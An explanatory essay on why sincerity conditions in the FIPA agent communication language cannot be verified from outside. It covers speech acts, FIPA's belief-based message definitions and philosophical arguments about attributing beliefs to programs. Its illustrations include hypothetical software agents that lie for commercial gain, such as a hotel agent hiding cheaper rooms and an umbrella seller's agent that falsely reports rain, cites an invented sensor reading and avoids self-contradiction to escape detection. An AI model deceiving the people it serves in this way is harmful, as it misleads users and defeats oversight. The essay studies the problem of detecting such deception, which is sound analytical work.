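# The semantic verification problem for agent communication languages defined by beliefs and intentions

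## What are agent communication languages, and why were their messages defined by beliefs and intentions?

An agent communication language (ACL) is a standard set of message types, with defined meanings, for programs built by different parties. It lets one program ask another a question, tell it a fact or request a task without knowing how the other works inside. The two best-known ACLs, both from the 1990s, are KQML, which came out of an American defence research project, and the language published by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities. The version in FIPA (2002) has a mentalistic semantics, which means that it defines messages by the beliefs, intentions and similar attitudes of sender and receiver. For instance, a program may "inform" another that a room is free only if it believes that the room is free. The semantic verification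 problem is the difficulty of checking such a condition from outside the program.

A software agent is a program that keeps running, takes in information about its surroundings, and acts for a user or owner with some freedom over what it does. Others have to ask it to do things, and it can refuse, whereas an ordinary software component executes any call another component makes to it. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, by Sadek, Bretier and Panaget of France Télécom, gives the example of a traveller's personal assistant that contacts a hotel's reservation agent, looking for a double room with a bath-tub and satellite television for under 300 francs. The traveller and the hotel want different things from the deal, and may well have bought their programs from different firms. A system like this, whose agents come from different owners and designers and need not share goals or be built the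 same way, is called an open system.

In an open system, the developers of different programs can't rely on consulting each other as colleagues would, so they have to agree beforehand on what messages mean. Older ways of connecting programs, such as remote procedure calls, require less agreement because the caller names a procedure and the other machine runs it. Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999) placed ACLs a level above this in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*. ACL messages carry propositions, rules and actions, and they describe a state that the sender wants, not a procedure to run. The receiver must work out what to do, so it needs to know whether the content is a claim, a question or an order. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) wrote that getting agents from different organisations to work together was perhaps the biggest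 obstacle to industrial use of agent technology.

### Speech acts

The designers of ACLs based their account of messages on speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in 1962 and John Searle developed in 1969. Suppose a railway clerk tells a traveller, "Your train leaves from gate 8." Austin called the uttering of this meaningful sentence the locutionary act. In uttering it, the clerk also informs the traveller of something, which is the illocutionary act. If the traveller then believes the clerk and walks to gate 8, Austin called these effects perlocutionary. The clerk does not control them, since the traveller can understand that the clerk is making an assertion and still not believe it.

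Human listeners often have to guess the illocutionary act. "We have to get up early tomorrow" can be a plain statement, an excuse to a host for leaving a party, or a hint to a partner to fetch the coats. An ACL puts the act in a label at the front of the message, such as "inform" or "request", so the receiver doesn't have to guess. This label is called the performative. Austin had used the word more narrowly, for utterances like "I hereby suggest you leave", which perform the act they name.

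Searle added a list of conditions for performing each act properly. The later dispute stems from one of them, the sincerity condition, which requires the speaker to have the attitude that the act expresses. A speaker must believe what they assert, want the hearer to comply with a request, and intend to keep a promise. A clerk who believes the train leaves from gate 3 but says gate 8 has still made an assertion, though an insincere one. A clerk who says gate 8 in good faith, not knowing that the railway has moved the train, is sincere but wrong. Because the condition concerns whether the speaker's words match the speaker's attitude, checking the departures board can't establish whether the clerk was sincere.

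### Messages as steps in a plan

Searle was writing about people. *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) extended the idea to computers. Planning programs of the time described an action by its preconditions and effects. To reach a goal, a program searched for an action with the right effect, then for actions that would make that action's preconditions true, and so on back to the present situation. Cohen and Perrault treated speaking in the same way. If a program models what other people believe and want, it can represent a speech act as an action whose effects are changes to that part of its model.

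In Cohen and Perrault's example, a system wants John out of the room. John's moving would achieve this, and its preconditions are that he is in the room and wants to move. He is in the room, but as far as the system can tell, he doesn't want to leave. The system therefore looks for something that would make him want to, and finds a step called "cause-to-want", which works if John believes that the system wants him to move. A request produces that belief, so the system plans one. Cohen and Perrault admitted that this makes getting people to want things look absurdly easy. Several of Searle's conditions follow from the planning and need no separate rule. For example, the system would plan no request if John already wanted to leave, and the sincerity condition on requesting is just the goal that started the planning.

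Their definition of informing was different. The speaker must believe the proposition before informing anyone of it, and the effect is that the hearer believes that the speaker believes it. Convincing the hearer that the proposition is true is a further step. The sincerity condition is a precondition of the act, but it plays no part in producing the effect. A hearer who thinks the clerk believes the gate is 8 will walk to gate 8 whether or not the clerk believes it. A liar could use the same planning method to produce the same effect, and only the stipulated precondition rules this out.

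Defining messages by beliefs and intentions appeals to engineers because it lets a program choose its own messages. FIPA illustrated this with Harry, who wants to hold a barbecue and needs to find out whether it is raining. Asking Sally whether she has bought Acme stock today wouldn't help him, whatever she answered, but asking her about the rain might. He can't assume that she will reply, since she is independent and may be busy. Even so, he can pick the right question by comparing what he wants with the change of mind each message should cause. A program can make the same comparison if the definition of each message type includes that change. If it has only a list of message names, it has nothing to compare, and the designer has to script every exchange in advance.

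Definitions of this kind can also be combined, so a program can in principle build a whole dialogue from a few basic acts. A yes-or-no question, for example, is a request that the other party inform the asker either that something is true or that it isn't.

### The belief operator

Cohen and Perrault formally defined "the speaker believes" using the logician Jaakko Hintikka's treatment of belief, and FIPA's standard uses the same kind of logic. The formula B_i p stands for "agent i believes that p". The logic defines belief in terms of possible worlds, which are ways the world might be. Agent i believes p if p is true in every possible world that i does not rule out.

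Before Harry asks Sally about the weather, he considers two worlds possible: R, in which it is raining, and D, in which it is dry. He believes only what is true in both, so he believes neither that it is raining nor that it is dry. Sally has looked out of the window, so she considers only R possible if the real world is R, and only D if it is D. She is right in both of the worlds Harry considers possible, so he believes that she knows whether it is raining, although he doesn't know which answer she believes. Cohen and Perrault wanted a logic that could express this state of mind because it is the one in which asking makes sense. If Sally tells Harry it is raining and he trusts her, he rules out D, and "B_Harry rain" becomes true.

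The real world need not be one of the open worlds. If Sally had looked at an old photograph instead of the window, she might leave only R open on a sunny day, and she would be sincere in telling Harry that it is raining. In FIPA's version of the logic, an agent's beliefs never contradict each other, and the agent is never mistaken about what it believes, though those beliefs may be false. An agent also believes everything that follows from its beliefs, however long the proof, because whatever follows from p is true in every world where p is true. Cohen and Perrault called the treatment "elegant, albeit too strong".

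Harry's open worlds were stipulated. The logic has no procedure for determining which worlds a running program leaves open, so somebody has to decide.

### From a telephone service to a standard

Cohen and Levesque (1988), in *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication*, went further than the 1979 paper. They derived Searle's conditions on requesting from general principles of rational action and a theory of imperatives, so they no longer had to treat requests as a basic notion. The derivation required a formal account of intention. In the closely related logic of David Sadek at France Télécom, an agent has a persistent goal if it keeps the goal until it believes it has succeeded or cannot succeed, and an intention is a persistent goal that leads the agent to act.

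Sadek developed his theory for practical use. At FIPA's opening meeting in New York in June 1996, Bouron and Sadek described it as the working core of a spoken dialogue system that used a theorem prover to draw inferences (*Participation to the FIPA opening meeting*, 1996). Callers could use the system to ask about France Télécom's voice information services. Its communication language, Arcol, had a few primitive acts, including inform, request and confirm, each with conditions on what the sender believes and intends.

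KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) was by then the established rival. It grew out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which the US defence research agency DARPA started around 1990, and it treats every agent as a kind of knowledge base that others can query. In an example from Labrou and colleagues, an agent named Joe sends a stock server an "ask-one" message about the price of IBM shares, and the server returns a "tell" message with the price, 14. For some years KQML's message types had only short English descriptions. Sadek and colleagues stressed this, repeating Cohen and Levesque's complaint that "deny" was ambiguous. An agent that denies a "tell" could mean that it never sent the message or that it doesn't believe the content. Different versions of KQML could not in general work together, although Labrou and colleagues attributed this mainly to research groups having little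 reason to make the effort. When Labrou and Finin supplied the missing definitions in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, they too made the sender's belief a precondition of "tell".

France Télécom offered Arcol to FIPA and promoted its exact definitions. In October 1997, Chiariglione announced in *FIPA 97 specification* that FIPA had approved its first set of specifications in Munich. The second part was an agent communication language. Sadek (2005) later confirmed in *Artimis Rational Dialogue Agent Technology* that the language's formalism and semantics came from Arcol.

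The definitions did not reflect the move to settings where the parties' interests may conflict. Cohen and Perrault had considered only conversations in which the parties typically cooperate on a task, and they said explicitly that they were not modelling obligations. Sadek's system talked to callers whom its owner wanted to help. Sincerity is a reasonable assumption in both settings, but much less so between a traveller's agent and a hotel's when money is at stake.

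### Why a standard needs a conformance test

Suppose the hotel's agent informs the traveller's assistant that it has no double rooms under 300 francs. The assistant books one for 450, and on arrival the traveller sees a sign in the lobby offering doubles at 280. The hotel's agent may have believed that it had a cheaper room and hidden this to sell the expensive one, in which case it broke the sincerity condition. If it was using last week's price list, it believed what it sent and did not break the condition. Or the message may have covered only rooms with a bathtub and the assistant misread it, in which case the fault is on the traveller's side. Who owes whom 170 francs, and which firm has to repair its program, depends on which of these happened.

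A standard is little use in a dispute if nobody can tell which agents follow it, and any maker can claim that theirs do. It therefore needs a conformance test, which checks whether an agent meets the defined conditions of every message it sends. Wooldridge described the task as determining, given a program and a language with a defined semantics, whether the program respects that semantics whenever it communicates in the language. He remarked that checking the format of messages is trivial. Checking that the sender believes them is harder, and critics soon argued that no outsider could do it.

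Cohen and Perrault had already raised this question. They began their list of what a theory of speech acts should explain by asking when an observer can believe that a speaker has performed an act sincerely. But their operators are meant for a speaker who is planning what to say and can consult its own beliefs. FIPA required any agent that uses the message types to follow its definitions, yet in December 2002, five years after Munich, it still left conformance testing to "further work". By then, Labrou and colleagues had written that as long as nobody could define or detect conformance, the semantics mattered much less in practice than one would think from the debate about it, and that programmers would care more about whether their agents could register and find one another.

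## What does the FIPA standard require of an agent that sends a message?

The conformance test that FIPA put off would have to check agents against the definitions in its library of message types. The version that FIPA made a standard in December 2002 has 22 types. The only one an agent must use is "not-understood", which tells another agent that the sender could not understand a message. FIPA decided early that its definitions would bind any agent that used them. In January 1997, after the first 17 submissions had come in, Chiariglione (1997) reported in *Results of Torino meeting* that the part of the specification on agent communication would be "normative", or binding.

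Each definition has two parts. The feasibility precondition (FP) is what must be true for an agent to send the message, and it mostly concerns the sender's attitudes. The rational effect (RE) is the result the sender aims at, but the receiver does not have to bring it about.

### Inform

Suppose Sally tells Harry, who is still planning his barbecue, that it is raining. Write i for Sally, j for Harry and φ for "it is raining". FIPA's definition of her message is:

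```
⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩
FP: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
RE: B_j φ
```

The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". The rest reads as follows.

| Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| B_i φ | Sally believes that it is raining |
| Bif_j φ | Harry believes that it is raining, or he believes that it is not |
| U_j φ | Harry isn't sure, but thinks rain more likely than not |
| Uif_j φ | Harry isn't sure, but leans one way or the other |
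| ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ) | Sally does not believe that Harry already has a view, firm or tentative |
| B_j φ | Harry believes that it is raining |

So Sally may send the message if she believes that it is raining and does not believe that Harry already has a view about this. Her aim is for Harry to believe that it is raining.

The first half of the FP is the sincerity condition. The second half is weaker than it looks, as FIPA pointed out, because Sally doesn't have to find out what Harry thinks before she speaks. She breaks the condition only if she believes that he already has a view.

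FIPA classed the second half as a matter of relevance, in the spirit of Paul Grice's maxims that speakers should say as much as is needed and keep to the point. It classed the first half as a matter of ability, saying that an agent is *able* to inform another of something only if it believes it. This is an odd way to treat sincerity, since for Searle an insincere assertion is still an assertion. Taken literally, FIPA's wording means that a lying agent has not informed anybody of anything, even if its message is labelled "inform". That doesn't help the receiver, which now has to work out whether the message was an inform at all.

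The second half also distinguishes "inform" from two similar message types. If Sally thinks Harry already considers rain likely, she should "confirm" it. If she thinks he believes it is dry, or considers that likely, she should "disconfirm" that it is dry. At most one of the three types is available in any situation, so a planning program never has to choose between two messages with the same effect.

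The definition above is a shortened version that FIPA called "operationalised". The complete version has infinitely many preconditions, because it covers what Sally believes about what Harry believes about what she believes, and so on. One of them, ¬B_i B_j ¬B_i φ, means that Sally must not believe that Harry thinks she doesn't believe it is raining. Under the complete version, a sender who expects the receiver to think it is lying can't inform that receiver, even if the sender is honest. FIPA printed the complete version in an annex "for completeness only".

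### Request and agree

A request is about an action, a, rather than a proposition:

```
⟨i, request(j, a)⟩
FP: FP(a)[i\j] ∧ B_i Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬B_i I_j Done(a)
RE: Done(a)
```

This time Harry is the sender, and he asks Sally to close the window. Done(a) means that the action has just taken place, and I_j Done(a) means that Sally intends to bring that about. Harry must believe that Sally would be the one to perform the action, and he must not already believe that she intends to. The remaining term, FP(a)[i\j], stands for the preconditions of the action that concern Harry's state of mind, and closing a window has none.

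This term matters when the action is a message. If Harry asks Sally to tell him whether it is raining, the standard allows her answer only if he doesn't already know. FIPA therefore required an agent that asks a yes-or-no question to have no view on the answer, not even a tentative one, and it put the same condition on questions such as "what is the price?". This rules out exam questions. It also forbids a traveller's agent that already knows a hotel's prices from asking for one of them to test whether the hotel's agent tells the truth.

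To agree to a request is, by definition, to inform the other agent of an intention:

```
⟨i, agree(j, ⟨i, act⟩, φ)⟩ ≡ ⟨i, inform(j, I_i Done(⟨i, act⟩, φ))⟩
```

FIPA defines "agree" in terms of "inform". When agent i agrees with agent j to do something once condition φ holds, i informs j that it intends to do it with φ true just beforehand. In FIPA's example, one agent asks another to deliver a box, and the second agrees but adds that the job has low priority. The preconditions of "inform" require the second agent to believe that it intends to make the delivery on those terms, and not to believe that the first agent already has a view on whether it has this intention. The rational effect is that the first agent believes the second has this intention. The definition describes the sender's state of mind when it sends the message and does not oblige it to make the delivery.

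Much of the library works the same way. Accepting a proposal, rejecting one and reporting a failure are all cases of "inform" with particular kinds of content, and cancelling a request is a case of "disconfirm". Even "not-understood" is an "inform", so an agent that uses as little of the standard as possible must still meet the sincerity condition.

### The five properties

The definitions alone don't explain why Sally would send a message, or what Harry may conclude when she does. To fill this gap, FIPA adopted five general properties that Sadek and colleagues had proposed along with Arcol. In the formulas, ⇒ means "if … then".

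Property 1 turns goals into messages. If an agent intends some result, it also intends to perform one of the acts that have this result as their RE, provided that it knows of such an act and has no reason not to perform it. Sally intends that Harry believe it is raining, so she comes to intend one of "inform", "confirm" and "disconfirm". By Property 2, an agent that intends an act either believes that the act is feasible or intends to reach that belief:

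```
I_i Done(a) ⇒ B_i Feasible(a) ∨ I_i B_i Feasible(a)
```

Sally therefore looks at the preconditions. As she has no idea what Harry thinks about the weather, only "inform" fits.

Property 3 goes from the message back to the goal. An agent that intends to perform an act also intends its rational effect:

```
I_i Done(a) ⇒ I_i RE(a)
```

Property 3 implies two conditions that the listed preconditions omit. Searle required that someone who makes a request want the hearer to comply, but the FP of "request" does not include what Harry wants. The FP of "inform" omits Sally's intention that Harry believe her, although FIPA's English description includes it. A tester who checked only the listed preconditions would miss both conditions.

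The last two properties are about anyone who observes a message, and here i is the observer. By Property 4, the observer believes that whoever performed the act intends its rational effect. Property 5 is the one that matters most for verification:

```
B_i(Done(a) ⇒ FP(a))
```

An observer believes that if an act has taken place, its preconditions hold. FIPA limited this to preconditions that do not refer to time, because only those persist after the sender has acted.

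The receiver's right to assume the sender is sincere follows in a few steps. Let i be Sally again, j be Harry, and a be Sally's message that it is raining.

1. B_j(Done(a) ⇒ FP(a)). This is Property 5 with Harry as the observer.
2. B_j Done(a). Harry has received the message, so he believes that she sent it.
3. B_j FP(a). In this logic an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so this follows from the first two lines.
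4. B_j B_i φ. The FP of "inform" begins with B_i φ, so Harry believes that Sally believes it is raining.

Property 4 adds that Harry believes Sally wants him to believe that it is raining. FIPA listed these two conclusions, in plain English, as what a receiver of an "inform" is "entitled" to believe. To believe that it is raining, Harry also has to think that Sally is right about the weather.

The derivation shows that Harry believes Sally is sincere, not that she is. All of Property 5 is inside the belief operator, so it describes what Harry believes about messages and their preconditions. If Sally is lying, he ends up with a false belief about her, which the logic allows. His belief would be justified if every agent in the system followed the standard, which is what a conformance test would have to establish.

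FIPA softened the wording, so that an observer is entitled to believe that the preconditions hold, whereas in the proposal by Sadek and colleagues it "has to come to believe" this. But FIPA kept the same formula and presented it as valid, meaning that it holds in every situation the logic can describe. An agent that followed the formula exactly could not even suspect another of lying. This fits badly with FIPA's remark that whether a receiver believes the content depends on its trust in the sender's "sincerity and reliability", because the formal model leaves the receiver only the sender's reliability to judge.

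### Perfect self-knowledge

FIPA called another feature of the logic "fundamental". Its agents are always right about their own attitudes:

```
φ ⇔ B_i φ     (where φ is itself an attitude of i)
```

The sign ⇔ means "if and only if". If φ is "Sally intends to close the window", the formula means that Sally has this intention if and only if she believes she has it. The same is true of her beliefs, desires and uncertainties, but she can be wrong about other things, such as whether it is raining.

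An agent can therefore be honestly mistaken in a message about the world, such as that it is raining, but not in a message about its own attitudes. Agreeing honestly to deliver a box requires B_i α, the belief that it has the intention to do so, and since α is one of its own attitudes, B_i α holds only if α does. FIPA itself relied on this step in its formula for cancelling a request. FIPA defines cancelling as disconfirming that one has the intention behind the request, so by substitution the FP should include the sender's belief that it no longer has that intention. The formula instead requires that the sender no longer have the intention, which is equivalent in the logic.

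FIPA's logic assumes that an agent can't be mistaken about its own intentions. For people this is a strong idealisation, since someone can sincerely promise to take up running and turn out never to have meant it. Programs can also fall short of it. Suppose a delivery agent has one component that plans its routes and another that writes its messages. The planner drops a job because the van is full, but the message component agrees to do the job before it receives the update. An engineer would call this a synchronisation bug. In FIPA's logic, either the agent intended the delivery at that moment or it broke the sincerity condition. The standard has no rule for deciding which component's record is the agent's intention.

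### Repeating an agreed price

The second precondition of "inform" also causes problems, even among honest agents. An early critic of Arcol described two agents that have negotiated a price of $5. The first wants to close the negotiation by repeating that the price is $5. It believes this, and it believes that the second agent does too, because they have just agreed on it.

In the Arcol proposal by Sadek and colleagues, the plain-language conditions for "inform" require the sender to believe that the receiver does *not* believe the proposition. The first agent believes that the receiver does believe it, so these conditions forbid the $5 message. The proposal goes on to give weaker formal definitions, and FIPA adopted the last of them, which requires only that the sender not believe that the receiver has a view. This allows a sender that has no idea what the receiver thinks to send the message.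 The first agent still cannot send the $5 message, because it believes B_j φ and therefore Bif_j φ, which makes the FP false. It cannot use "confirm" either, because that requires the sender to believe that the receiver is unsure.

Deleting the second precondition would not solve the problem. Under a FIPA axiom, an agent does not intend what it believes is already so (I_i φ ⇒ ¬B_i φ). By Property 3, an agent that intends to inform another of the price intends the receiver to believe it. If the sender thinks the receiver already believes it, the axiom rules out that intention and therefore the message. The problem comes from assuming that every "inform" aims to change the receiver's beliefs, when people repeat an agreed price to put the deal on record.

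FIPA designed the three message types so that they never overlap, but they also fail to cover an ordinary case that doesn't involve bargaining. Suppose Sally wants to tell Harry that it is raining. She knows that he has read a forecast but doesn't know what it predicted. She may not "inform" him that it is raining, because she believes that he already has a view. She may not "confirm" it, because she doesn't believe that he considers rain likely but uncertain. She may not "disconfirm" that the weather is dry, because she doesn't believe that he expects dry weather.

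A tester who took the preconditions literally would have to fail agents for repeating themselves or for mentioning the weather to someone who has seen a forecast. Most designers would presumably ignore the rule in such cases, without harm. But it would then be hard to insist that they take the first half of the same FP seriously.

### Limits that FIPA stated itself

The formal model is in an annex that FIPA titled "informative" but declared normative, so agents that claim to conform must behave in accordance with it. FIPA added that readers could still treat the annex as informative because it repeats what the rest of the document contains. The repetition is not exact, because the two set different conditions for requests. In the main text, Harry may ask Sally to close the window as long as he doesn't believe that she intends to. In the annex, he must believe that closing it is *not* a persistent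 goal of hers (B_i ¬PG_j Done(a)). If he doesn't know whether she plans to close it, his request conforms to the main text but violates the annex.

In a footnote to "confirm" and "disconfirm", FIPA also concedes that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but it treats such cases as beyond the scope of the specification. An agent can keep a secret honestly by answering a question with "refuse", so the hotel's agent may decline to discuss its cheaper rooms. If it denies having any, it violates the definition of "inform", but the standard gives the traveller's agent no guidance on how to respond.

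FIPA also did not require any particular design. It described the annex as a way to fix the meanings of messages and "not a proposed architecture". An agent's goals and intentions could be explicit entries in a data structure, as in programs built on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, or implicit in the call stack of a simple Java program, which is the list of procedures the program has started but not finished. This freedom is valuable in an open system, where firms want to connect the software they already have. But it also means that a tester who obtained the program might not find anything in it labelled as a belief.

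FIPA left conformance testing to later work and admitted that it had not solved the problem of demonstrating "in an unambiguous way" that an agent matches the formal model. It also didn't require new message types to be testable. Under the experimental version of the standard from August 2001, anyone proposing a new type had to supply several things, including a formal model, a description in ordinary language, examples and a case for its usefulness, but not a method for telling whether an agent was using the type correctly.

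## Why can an outside observer not tell whether an agent meets that requirement?

Suppose a tester has a record of every message the hotel's agent has sent and wants to know whether each "inform" met FIPA's definition. The tester can check the messages' format and can often find out whether their content was true. The argument that these checks are not enough has three premises.

1. An agent conforms to the standard only if it believes φ whenever it sends "inform φ".
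2. In an open system, an outside observer has only the agent's messages, its other visible actions and the state of the surroundings to go on.
3. An agent that believes φ and an agent that doesn't can send the same messages and take the same visible actions in the same surroundings.

**Conclusion:** an outside observer cannot tell from this evidence whether the agent conforms.

An obvious reply to the second premise is to give the tester the program. The critics answered that the tester still could not tell whether the agent meets the requirement. Their reasons involve three separate problems, and solving one does not solve the next.

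| Problem | What the tester has | What the tester lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Messages and visible actions | The program and its internal state |
| Attribution | The program and its state as well | An agreed rule for which beliefs and intentions they amount to |
| Computational | Such a rule as well | A way of applying it that is sure to finish, at a bearable cost |

The literature often fails to separate these difficulties. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, put the first two in consecutive sentences in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1999). He wrote that nobody can verify mental concepts without access to an agent's internal construction, and that under the theories of the time the construction would not determine a unique set of beliefs and intentions anyway. A firm that published its source code would remove the first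 difficulty but not the second. Wooldridge, whose formal version of the argument assumes the tester already has the program, relied on the second. He wrote that "we do not currently understand" how to attribute mental states like FIPA's to programs.

The computational problem arises from the logic, and a tester reaches it only after solving the other two problems. Labrou and colleagues noted that logics which combine several attitudes often have no efficient implementation, and that some are not computable at all. For example, to check the second half of the precondition for "inform", the tester has to confirm that the sender does *not* believe that the receiver has a view. This means showing that the belief doesn't follow from the sender's other beliefs by any proof, however long. FIPA's logic includes statements about "all" and "some", and no procedure is guaranteed to settle such a question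 in a logic that expressive.

### Agent Avi and the rain

In 1998 Singh illustrated the attribution problem with an agent, Avi, that sends "inform(raining)" to another agent, Bob. Anyone can see that Avi sent the message, but Singh asked how anyone could tell whether Avi believes it is raining, and rejected three ways of deciding.

One way to check an agent's beliefs is to look for an explicit belief store. By this test, Avi believes that it is raining if the string "raining" is in a data structure called "beliefs". This is easy to check unambiguously if the observer has the code. But most practical agents have no such structure, and FIPA deliberately did not require one, so the test would exclude them even if they were honest. Singh also pointed out that two agents with identical "beliefs" structures might act so differently, because of the rest of their programs, that nobody could be sure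 they believed the same things. One might close the windows whenever "raining" is in the list, while the other never reads the list. The test would also be easy to cheat. A maker could add a line of code that copies the content of each outgoing message into "beliefs" just before sending it, and the agent would pass every time.

If no data structure determines what Avi believes, a tester could try to infer its beliefs from its design and behaviour as a whole. Singh objected that without an explicit representation, "anyone can claim anything" about what an agent believes. If Avi closes the windows, its maker can say that Avi believed it was raining, and a customer can say that Avi closes them at six every evening and has no beliefs about the weather.

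That leaves the designer's word. Singh thought the existing approaches ended up relying on it, so that Avi complies if its designer wants it to. Compliance then depends on how somebody has documented the program, not on what the program is or does, and a designer could establish it by inserting the comment "This program is correct". Singh called this position incoherent. Labrou and Finin, who supported KQML, had seen the same danger. In *Towards a standard for an Agent Communication Language* (1997), they wrote that designers could treat the formal definitions as a reference and declare that they complied, although nobody had a way to test the code.

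Singh's example also works for requests. If Avi requests rain from Bob, FIPA's definition requires Avi to believe that Bob would be the one to produce it, and a tester is no better able to detect this belief than the one "inform" requires.

### Which beliefs does a thermostat have?

Singh's quick dismissal of the second test needs more defence, because a serious body of philosophy supports that test. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, if one does it conservatively, and sometimes necessary. He later allowed even a thermostat three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. He agreed that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he included it for the same reason that mathematicians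 include zero and one among the numbers, although nobody needs arithmetic to count a single thing.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this practice the intentional stance: predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer could in theory predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is usually far easier to ask what a player who wanted to win would do. Dennett counted a thing as an intentional system only in relation to somebody's attempts to explain and predict its behaviour.

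What it means to have a belief affects whether there is anything for a test of sincerity to detect. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasted two views. On the first, having a particular belief is like having a particular virus, an objective internal fact that outsiders can often guess correctly. On the second, it is more like having style or talent, which is a matter of interpretation. Dennett's own position was in between. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum essay on his work, he held that there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour from a given observer's point of view, and that the beliefs correspond to real patterns in that behaviour.

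For a conformance test, though, the beliefs have to be specific enough to compare with a message. Suppose a thermostat sends "inform(the room is warm)" whenever its sensor reads above 19 degrees, and someone holds a candle under the sensor in a freezing room. On one interpretation, the thermostat believes that the room is warm, so its message is sincere but mistaken. On another, it correctly believes that the reading is above 19 but has no belief about the room, so its message breaks the sincerity condition. Both interpretations predict every message it sends and every time it switches the heating. An engineer can use either, but a tester has to choose one, and that choice determines whether the thermostat passes.

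An interpreter who can also choose which desires to attribute to an agent can make almost any action fit almost any belief. A man who takes an umbrella out may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or believe that it will be sunny and want shade. Avi's maker will naturally choose a combination of beliefs and desires under which Avi counts as honest.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* discusses whether beliefs are real by comparing them with centres of gravity, which are abstract points and not parts of an object. Two engineers who know how a chair's mass is distributed will calculate the same centre of gravity, even though they couldn't find it by sawing the chair open. The comparison fails for programs because the engineers have no equivalent formula for working out a program's beliefs.

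Stricter rules for ascribing beliefs would help only a little. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", under which mental terms are legitimate only if they bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The condition excludes thermostats but may well include Avi, and the tester would then still have to establish which beliefs Avi has.

Even if an agent had an explicit belief store whose meaning everyone accepted, observers with different theories of belief could look at the same store and the same messages and disagree about whether the agent was sincere. Labrou and Finin considered an agent A that tells B that X is true, and later that X implies Y. Under FIPA's logic, A then believes Y. Labrou and Finin refused to build this into KQML, because A might be a simple agent that draws no inferences, or might not want to be liable for its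 private reasoning. Now suppose A sends a third message saying that Y is false. Under FIPA's logic, A has contradicted itself, so if its beliefs did not change between messages, it broke the sincerity condition at least once. Under Labrou and Finin's approach, that conclusion does not follow if A never infers Y.

Singh accepted that designers may find the intentional stance useful for building agents. But he objected that it doesn't let anyone work out the unique beliefs and intentions of an arbitrary agent from its design and environment.

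### An agent that runs out of room for goals

Intentions raise the same difficulty, and FIPA heard about it before approving its first specifications. On 28 February 1997, the KQML group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) posted comments on the draft of FIPA's language. UMBC's *KQML Papers and presentations* lists Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin as the authors. They were promoting a rival language, but they asked specific questions that a programmer would have had to answer.

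They imagined an agent that follows FIPA's model but has limited resources. It keeps its persistent goals in a fixed-length list and drops recent ones when the list is full. They asked whether such an agent still complied with the message definitions, and whether its developer was supposed to check.

Suppose that on Monday morning an agent agrees to find out a price for Harry and adds this to its list of goals. In the afternoon the list overflows and the agent discards the goal. An agent may give up a persistent goal only if it believes that it has succeeded or cannot succeed, but this agent gave up for lack of space. So the goal was never a persistent one, and the agent never had the intention it told Harry about. Since agents in FIPA's logic can't be mistaken about their own intentions, its "agree" was insincere. Yet on Monday morning nothing in the program distinguished this goal from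 others that the agent went on to achieve.

Labrou and Finin also asked what would stop a very pessimistic agent from routinely dropping its goals because it doesn't believe it can achieve them. Such an agent satisfies at least the letter of the definition of a persistent goal. Harry can't tell the pessimist from the agent with the full list, because both agree and then do nothing, even though only the agent with the full list has broken the standard.

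They described the general problem as a theory of agency that "creeps into" the meaning of messages. Every agent using the language would need goals of the kind the theory describes, but in an open system one can assume very little about what goes on inside an agent. They recommended a standard with fewer constraints until people had more experience using agents in large applications.

### Two senders with the same log

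Suppose two agents send "inform(raining)" to commuters' assistants. One belongs to a weather service and sends the message when a sensor on the roof is wet. The other belongs to an umbrella seller, has no information about the weather, and sends the message at rush hour if more than 40 umbrellas are unsold. By chance, their logs for one week are identical, so an outsider who sees only those logs cannot tell the agents apart.

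| Message sent | Actual weather | Why the weather agent sent it | Why the seller's agent sent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8:10 | Rain | Sensor wet | Rush hour, 55 umbrellas left |
| Wednesday, 17:30 | Rain | Sensor wet | Rush hour, 48 left |
| Friday, 8:05 | Dry | Sensor wet from a window cleaner's hose | Rush hour, 43 left |

On the natural reading, the weather agent believed each time that it was raining, so it was sincere all three times and wrong on Friday. The seller's agent never had any belief about rain, so it broke the sincerity condition all three times, even though two of its messages were true. A tester who compares the logs with the weather records will find one false message from each agent and no difference between the agents.

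Asking more questions would help the tester learn which agent's messages are reliable, which may be all that a commuter cares about. If the tester asks both agents about the rain every hour for a month, the weather agent's answers should mostly match the weather, while the seller's agent can at best guess. Its wrong answers wouldn't establish that the seller's agent is insincere, because an honest agent with a broken sensor would do just as badly.

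The seller could then connect the agent to a weather service and have it answer correctly except on dry mornings when there are umbrellas to sell, when it falsely reports rain. This brings the agent closer to the standard, because on wet days it now has the information it sends. It rarely lies, and when it does, it can blame a wet sensor and make up a reading if asked for one.

The tester's best chance of finding a violation is to catch the agent contradicting itself. Suppose that at 8:05 on Friday a second assistant asks the seller's agent whether it is raining, and the agent informs it that there is no rain. FIPA's logic does not allow an agent to believe both that it is raining and that it isn't, so at least one of the two messages broke the sincerity condition. Singh noted that contradictory statements made at about the same time can reveal insincerity. This is an exception to the argument's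 conclusion, because the tester has found a violation without inspecting the program. But the tester has to be sure that one agent sent both messages, that it learned nothing new in between, and that the messages didn't come from separate components with different records. The method also fails if an insincere agent keeps track of what it has told everyone and avoids contradicting itself.

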